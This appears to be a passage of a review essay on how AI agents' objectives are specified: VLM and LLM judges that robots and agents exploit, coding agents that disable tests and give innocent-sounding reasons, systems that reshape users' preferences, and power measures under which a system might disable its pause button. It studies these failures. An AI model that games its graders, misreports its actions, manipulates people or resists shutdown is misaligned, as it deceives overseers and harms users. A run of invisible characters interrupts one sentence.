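Many desired states have no sensor that can detect them. To reward a robot for opening the right drawer, developers often use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They train it on videos of attempts labeled as successes or failures until its outputs match the labels. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), researchers first used such models to classify finished tasks and later trained them to estimate progress as well.

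These judges tend to accept failed attempts if developers simply ask for a yes or no. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 16-frame videos and accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which cut the number of false successes. General models can score attempts too high or too low. In examples from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to lay a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as asked.

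Training an agent against a judge can make some errors much more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, using different judges as the reward. At the start, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points each rate rose during training.

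| Source of the reward | Success | Failure with the wrong drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a learned judge | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record of the drawers | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with redrawn images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have approved of the first robot. Robometer also looked accurate beforehand, because most failures were attempts that made little progress and were easy to recognise. Its AUROC was 0.85 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.54, little better than guessing, for separating successes from wrong-drawer attempts.

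Both rates rose because training multiplies the share of each outcome by roughly e^(λ × score), as in Marklund and colleagues' model of optimisation pressure. Suppose successes, wrong drawers and other failures start at 17, 14 and 69 per cent and score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1. With λ = 2, the shares become about 31, 23 and 46 per cent. Successes get the judge's highest score, but wrong drawers still become more common because they replace other failures, which score much lower.

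An agent that stops once it reaches the desired state will also stop in the wrong state if its judge wrongly classifies that state as a success. Robometer's standard method ends an attempt when the judge's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of attempts, 89 per cent of the failures involving the wrong drawer passed this threshold, compared with 73 per cent of the successes.

The effect carried over to a physical robot, which failed by opening the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of 120 trials before training with Robometer and 24.2 per cent after. Luo and colleagues largely removed the effect by redrawing the images with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original position. The upper drawer then looked untouched, so opening it earned no reward. This method requires a simulator that can redraw the scene, and it prevents the judge from penalising a robot that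 opens the middle drawer but also leaves the upper one open.

### Graders made from language models

Language models also judge whether agents have finished tasks on computers. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested such judges on web tasks and found that none had a precision above 70 per cent, so at least 30 per cent of the runs each judge marked as successful were failures. Fixed rules recognised only 55.9 per cent of real successes because they rejected runs over unimportant differences.

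Newer judges are stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 runs from the same benchmark. The general language models among them were right 77 to 89 per cent of the time when they judged a run successful, but they recognised only 35 to 65 per cent of the real successes. A greenhouse controller with such a judge would often keep watering soil that was already moist.

Some graders do better, such as the judge in *iOSWorld* (2026), which read the full record of phone tasks and showed no strong bias towards leniency or strictness. It disagreed with people on 148 criteria, and was too lenient on 79 of them and too strict on 69. People don't always agree with each other either. Before discussing their differences, annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed an average of 88.4 per cent of the time about whether a run had succeeded.

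A grader's error rate on ordinary work can understate the risk once an agent searches for answers that pass. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such graders, cites a language model that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones. In other experiments, graders often accepted answers that consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6 per cent. Grading each step of the reasoning didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, a model lost 43 per cent of the reward it had gained in training when researchers rephrased its answers. A stricter grader can avoid most false passes, but one that accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers also rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones.

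### What a log leaves out

Actions are usually easier to record than states. The software that runs an agent can log each command somewhere the agent can't edit, but nobody can measure the moisture of every handful of soil. Judging a long record takes a lot of work, though. To assess how a computer agent reached its final state, the graders in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) have to match hundreds of steps to dozens of subgoals and decide whether each step made progress.

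The log also doesn't show what an action was for. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, give the example of a coding agent that turns one line of a test into a comment, so that the computer skips it. The agent may be running an experiment to find a fault or disabling a test it can't pass, and the command is the same in both cases.

One system requires an agent to state a reason for each action and, before each command, to choose one of seven types, such as "collect information" or "change state". The system then compares the declared type with what the command did to the files. In tests with two models on programming tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, the models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. Their stated reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of those 49.

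Comparing the declared types with the effects exposed only 3 of the 49 cases of cheating, and the models had also disclosed all 3. One reason is that most cheating used file-editing tools, for which the system assigned the type itself. The high rate of exposure therefore came from the models' own disclosures, which had no consequences for them in this experiment. If developers penalised every disclosed cheat, an agent would have a reason to give a more innocent explanation. One model that changed a test gave only this reason: "The test expecting 0 is incorrect."

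The greenhouse log has the same limitation. It may show that the controller ran the misting nozzle for four minutes, which would be normal if the seedlings beside the probe were dry. To find out whether the controller was watering them or faking a reading, the grower has to feel the soil in the rest of the bed. The grower could easily use the log to check compliance with a ban on that nozzle, but the ban would leave the seedlings dry, and the controller could still flood the soil around the probe with a hose.

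## Can the wellbeing or freedom of people be the desired state?

A system that looks after people can reach its target by changing the people. Suppose a companion chatbot has to keep a lonely man content. It could help him make friends, or it could persuade him over several months that he doesn't need any. Unlike tampering with a sensor, successful persuasion would achieve the desired state, and even a perfect measurement would confirm that he is content.

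Software already affects people's moods and opinions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the selection of posts shifted the emotions users expressed. In another study, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised and reported greater wellbeing. Anyone who proposes people's wellbeing or freedom as the desired state therefore has to explain what stops the agent from changing people to fit the target.

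### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers may not know which beliefs are better, or may think it wrong for a machine to rank them. But leaving beliefs out of the reward is not enough, because an agent can still influence them to achieve something else.

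Suppose a news app earns a point for each click. A reader clicks on 50 per cent of gardening articles and 40 per cent of football articles, but seeing ten football articles would make her a fan who clicks on 90 per cent of later ones. Over 100 articles, gardening earns 50 points. Football earns 4 points from the first ten articles and 81 from the other ninety, or 85 in total. The app would therefore earn more points by making her a football fan, even though it gets no points for changing her tastes.

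Farquhar and his coauthors propose scoring an action only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate state. The agent first estimates how that state would develop under some default behaviour, then calculates the reward for each action as if the state developed that way regardless:

score of action a = expected return of a, with the delicate state set to its course under the default

They call this a path-specific objective, because it drops every causal path from the action to the reward that runs through the delicate state. If the default is that the reader's tastes stay as they are, football scores 40 and gardening 50, so the app recommends gardening. If she becomes a football fan by watching the World Cup, the app observes her new tastes and recommends football. The app therefore differs from an agent with a side-effect penalty, which might try to keep her tastes constant. One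 remedy for reward tampering is to have the agent score plans with its current reward function. That remedy is a special case of a path-specific objective, with the reward function as the delicate state.

In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long way. But if the person falls in for another reason, this agent takes the short way. It has no incentive to control where the person is, so it has no incentive to push them in or to pull them out.

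The larger experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article over 2,000 steps, repeated with 100 random seeds. By assumption, users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked used the service more. At regular intervals, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst, which favoured any that had made their users more predictable. Farquhar and his coauthors changed this selection so that it scored recommenders on the preferences users would have had otherwise. They tried three estimates of those preferences:

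- the users' initial preferences
- a rule by which each user's favourite topic slowly grows
- a simulation of what random recommendations would have done

All three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, without meaningfully harming accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Preferences still drifted, however, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which was enough to change their preferences in this simulation.

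Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, so that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They can show that a system is unstable by finding an example, but proving stability is an open problem. Their method also needs a causal model of the surroundings, at least partial observation of the delicate state, and in general a simulation, because experiments alone can't identify these effects over several steps.

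Of the answers considered here, theirs explains most clearly what stops the agent, but it does so by giving up the goal. The chatbot would have no reason to talk the lonely man out of wanting friends or to relieve his loneliness.

### Flourishing as somewhere to settle

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Flourishing here includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, in proportions that vary between people and cultures.

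Laukkonen and colleagues describe the aim using attractors, an idea from the mathematics of changing systems. A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there after a push, so the bottom is an attractor. They picture AI behaviour as a landscape with attractors for failures such as flattery and manipulation. Safety rules push behaviour away from these failures but leave a wide region that is merely "not-unsafe". They want developers to add attractors for behaviour that benefits people, and suggest that these might draw a system away from flattery before anyone has to patch it.

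Laukkonen and colleagues' image of a landscape with attractors leaves unclear how hard the system should push. An attractor sounds like a setpoint, since a marble at the bottom of a bowl can roll no further. But they also write of optimising towards attractors and maximising flourishing, while warning against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise.

Laukkonen and colleagues rely on consent to protect against changing the person. Users and communities decide what the system should pursue, and some may want one that only follows instructions. A student might authorise an assistant to hold her to her plan of studying in the evenings, which Laukkonen and colleagues would call consented guidance. If the company providing the assistant chose that goal for her, they would call it "technocratic imposition".

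Consent is good protection at first, but it can become a delicate state itself, because after several years the assistant may have influenced what the student consents to next. Likewise, the man who has learned to do without friends would gladly renew his chatbot's instructions.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should model the influence and limit it. They describe preferences as layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. In their model, the state at time t includes the outside world x, the person's preferences θ and the person's beliefs b. The system's action a and the way it presents information m affect all of them:

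(x, θ, b) at t + 1 depends on (x, θ, b, a, m) at t

The system tries to increase the person's estimated wellbeing over the whole course of events, subject to five constraints. It must not cause too much conflict between the layers of preference, and the person must endorse the course of events at the end. It must keep its influence within a set limit, and it must not make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should protect their options.

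The requirement of endorsement gives little protection by itself, because it uses the person's final preferences. The lonely man would endorse his treatment precisely because the persuasion had worked. The influence budget has to do most of the work. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits the gap both at each step and in total:

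gap at time t ≤ δ, and the sum of all gaps ≤ B

Suppose a reader's taste for long articles would stay at 0.60 under the baseline, but a recommender lowers it to 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 over three months. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which total 0.30, so a budget of 0.25 rules out this policy. The same budget also rules out a single lasting change of 0.05 after five months, because the gap counts again every month. The size of the budget is therefore hard to interpret without a time period.

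Another weakness of the formula is that it compares averages. A moderate voter might be at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a system were equally likely to turn him into an extremist of either kind, his expected position would still be 0 and the system would use none of the budget. Comparing the whole range of possible results would reveal the change.

Designers also have to choose the baseline. For a news app it might be minimal intervention, while for a teaching system Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor, who changes pupils a great deal. They concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They also discuss an alternative criterion by Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have. This criterion is too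 strict, because it always accepts inaction and would often accept little else.

Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which changes count as improvements. Someone has to choose the numerical limit that stops the agent, and that limit applies to a quantity that can't be observed directly.

### Protecting what people are able to do

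Other researchers make people's options the whole objective. Empowerment is a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what happens later. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S_T is the state T steps later, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Someone who can't leave a corridor has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and someone who can reach any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

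A robot can help a person without knowing which room they want to reach. In one example, a robot controls four doors, but one is too small for the person and two lead to the same place. By opening one of those two and the remaining door, the robot lets the person reach every place available to them. A robot that tried to guess the person's goal might open only the wrong door.

Du and colleagues tested this on a grid where four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The table shows the results of 100 trials. The average number of steps includes only successful trials.

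| How the assistant decided | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximised a quick substitute for empowerment | 100% | 6.71 |
| Knew the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

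When inference failed, the assistant had put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. Maximising empowerment avoided this but took longer, because the assistant also opened routes the person didn't need.

Empowerment is slow to compute, so the substitute simulates random actions and measures the variance of the final states. When real people steered a simulated spacecraft, an assistant that used this substitute learned to steady the craft, and they landed successfully more often. But variance measures how far apart the final states are rather than how many there are. If someone can reach only the two ends of a street, at 0 and 10, the variance is 25 and their empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach all eleven houses from 0 to 10, the variance falls to 10, although their empowerment rises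 to 3.5 bits.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) argues that this substitute is hard to use in complex settings and may not help people reach the states they want. The paper instead measures "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what the person does and the states that follow, summed over time with discounting. A neural network estimates it by learning which future states tend to follow which actions. This method beat earlier ones on harder versions of the block grid and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The paper proves that effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people achieve their own goals on average, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the person can eventually reach every state, and people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not spread evenly, since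 there are some states that hardly anyone wants.

Because effective empowerment depends on actual behaviour, it can reward an assistant for changing people. A woman who always makes tea at four o'clock has no effective empowerment over her drink, because an action that never varies carries no information. If she chose tea or coffee at random, she would have 1 bit. An assistant that maximised this measure for her alone would score higher if it disrupted her habits. Averaging over many people with different tastes would reduce the effect. The definition of Du and colleagues avoids it, because it considers what she could do.

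An assistant can also empower one person at another's expense, for example by clearing a block from its user's path and leaving it in a neighbour's doorway. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander to this kind of simulation. The researchers trained the assistant only to maximise its user's empowerment and measured the bystander's separately. They found that the bystander could lose power even in very simple settings. They kept both people's behaviour fixed, so the bystander could not adapt or object.

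### A measure of power for everybody

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to cover everyone affected. They define a person's power from the probability V(g) that the person would achieve each possible goal g if they pursued it:

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)²

Someone who can be sure of reaching any of four places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, X is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives extra weight to reliability.

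The probabilities account for human error, so more options are not always better. Heitzig and Potham assume that people choose correctly less often as the number of options grows. For a person of a certain reliability, X is about 1.6 with two options, 2.1 with six and 1.6 with twenty, so the system would offer about six.

To combine people's power at any one moment, the system uses

U = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^1.1

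Suppose Anna and Ben can each choose between two goals, so the sum in brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the system takes away one of Anna's goals, her term rises to 1. Ben's term stays above 0 however many goals he gets in return, so the sum is above 1 and the system has made things worse. The same is true whenever the system reduces one person to a single goal in order to give more to somebody who already has at least two.

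The system maximises the long-term total of U only "softly", meaning it favours better actions but does not always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham soften the maximisation because their measure may omit aspects of power that the system would otherwise sacrifice. Heitzig's SatisfIA project rejects maximising any function of the world's state. In Heitzig and Potham's one learning experiment, a robot and a person shared a small grid with a locked door. The robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way in all five training runs, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

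The measure partly addresses the question about changing people. The system doesn't estimate people's actual goals, so it gains nothing by changing them. The lonely man's chatbot would score higher if he could find friends whenever he wanted, but persuading him not to want them wouldn't raise its score.

But the measure also depends on what people believe and how well they decide, and the system can change both. The system therefore has a reason to teach people to choose more reliably, which many would welcome. Heitzig and Potham also found that it might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs led them to cooperate better. They suggest penalizing the system for the difference between what people expect others to do and what others do.

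The system doesn't reliably accept being switched off either. According to their mathematical analysis, it would usually enable a pause button but not a destroy button, since it can't help anyone after its destruction. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. Byrnes's requirement that humans remain in control would rule this out. A system that pursues a state in which people can achieve many goals may sacrifice their control over it.

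All these measures also require someone to decide which options matter. If every distinguishable result counts equally, choosing among 1,024 television channels is worth 10 bits and choosing whether to leave the house is worth 1 bit. An assistant could then lock the front door, install the television and record a large gain in freedom. Heitzig and Potham can avoid this only by choosing the list of possible goals well, which brings back part of the problem of describing what people value.

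### Help that aims to become unnecessary

Human carers face the same difficulty, since they have power over people whose interests they are supposed to serve. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, compares care with the ways developers have told machines what to do. A machine given a hand-written reward resembles a subordinate working for incentives, while one that uses inverse reinforcement learning resembles an apprentice who watches what a person does and adopts the person's goal. Christian considers the second method closer to care, in which the more capable party takes on the goals of the less capable one.

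Adopting someone's goals is not enough, though, because a machine that inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would help him gamble. Christian adds that a carer should accept people as they are and help them to care for one another and eventually do without the carer.

He illustrates both points with fiction. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), a Machine feeds, houses and treats everyone in separate underground rooms. Its society kills infants who seem likely to grow too strong, on the grounds that they would long for trees to climb and never be happy there. This is a brutal way to fit people to a target, because it leaves only those suited to the care on offer. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), the effect is gradual. An automated house does everything for a family, and when the father removes its painting machine so that his son will learn to paint,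 the boy says he only wants to look, listen and smell.

The aim of becoming unnecessary rules out the Machine and the house, but it would be a poor measure to optimise. A care robot scored on how much a patient does unaided could raise its score by refusing to help her as well as by teaching her to dress herself.

Sometimes a carer also has to refuse a request. Christian suggests four possible reasons for refusing, which differ in how well they protect the person from being reshaped. A carer who refuses because of their own wishes, as when a parent keeps a child away from an electrical socket, may be right, but the child's wishes don't constrain them. A carer who relies on the gratitude of the person's future self helps to shape that self, and endorsement has the same weakness in Kanwal and Tran's model. Refusing in order to serve the person's higher goals protects them better if they stated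 those goals beforehand. Under an objective standard of wellbeing, a carer gains nothing by changing the person's opinion, but someone has to set the standard, and the person may reject it.

### Promoting kindness kindly

Good care also depends on how the carer acts, and Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, bases a different approach to AI objectives on this. The essay argues that rational people take part in practices such as mathematics, friendship and art, rather than directing their actions at final goals. In these practices, doing something well tends to lead to more of it being done well.

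Grietzer draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which an excellent proof builds on earlier excellent work and makes more of it possible. A mathematician who only followed rules for writing proofs, regardless of the results, would be performing a ritual, while one who only wanted as much good mathematics as possible might use bribery or threats. Actual mathematicians care about the future of their subject but try to influence it by doing good mathematics, which Grietzer ​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​summarizes as "promote x x-ingly".

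The formula fits neither an action-centred nor a state-centred objective, because it judges an action by its quality and by the good activity it leads to. For virtues such as kindness, he proposes adding two scores:

U(a) = f(kindness of a) + g(expected kindness of later actions)

Both scores have an upper limit, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f can reach 10 and g can reach 3. A kind conversation might score 8 + 1 = 9. A cruel trick scores at most 2 + 3 = 5, no matter how many kind things it would allow the agent to do later. A slightly less kind act that teaches the agent a lot might score 7 + 3 = 10, so the agent would choose it. Without the limits, the agent would choose even a very cruel act if it expected the act to allow enough kindness later.

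This directly answers the question about changing people. An agent that promotes friendship in a friendly way won't manipulate someone into feeling befriended, because manipulation is unfriendly. Schmer-Galunder's example of the delayed return gift relies on a similar idea.

The answer depends on whether the agent judges kindness correctly. Grietzer suggests that a language model could supply the ratings in training, so an agent might learn to take actions that the model wrongly rates as kind. His proposal also assumes that very kind actions which promote further kindness are almost always available. He supports this assumption with examples, such as the many effective techniques available to a nice manager, but not with experiments.

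Grietzer also acknowledges that it can be unclear which actions belong to a practice. Picking up a pen is presumably part of doing mathematics, but it is harder to say whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it takes over the Earth's resources for computing power. An AI marriage therapist on Mars might treat one couple perfectly but strip the Earth of resources to do so. His remedy is for an agent to carry out every practice kindly, honestly and respectfully, so safety depends mostly on these general virtues.

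A reader of the newsletter edition of Grietzer's essay accepts that how people pursue something can be part of what makes it good, but doubts that this applies to machines. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If machines have some other kind of excellence, Grietzer has to explain what it is and why it would agree with human virtues. This objection is strong against his claim that such agency is natural for AI, but weaker against the proposal to train for it, because developers can choose kindness or mathematics as the x in the formula without first discovering what machines are naturally good at.

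The reader also objects that Grietzer warns against imposing outside standards on a practice and then imposes human standards on machines. Designers of any AI system have to impose some standard, so the objection shows an inconsistency in his argument more than a reason to stop doing so. The reader similarly calls human virtues "the best available prosthetic" until somebody knows what a machine's own virtues would look like.
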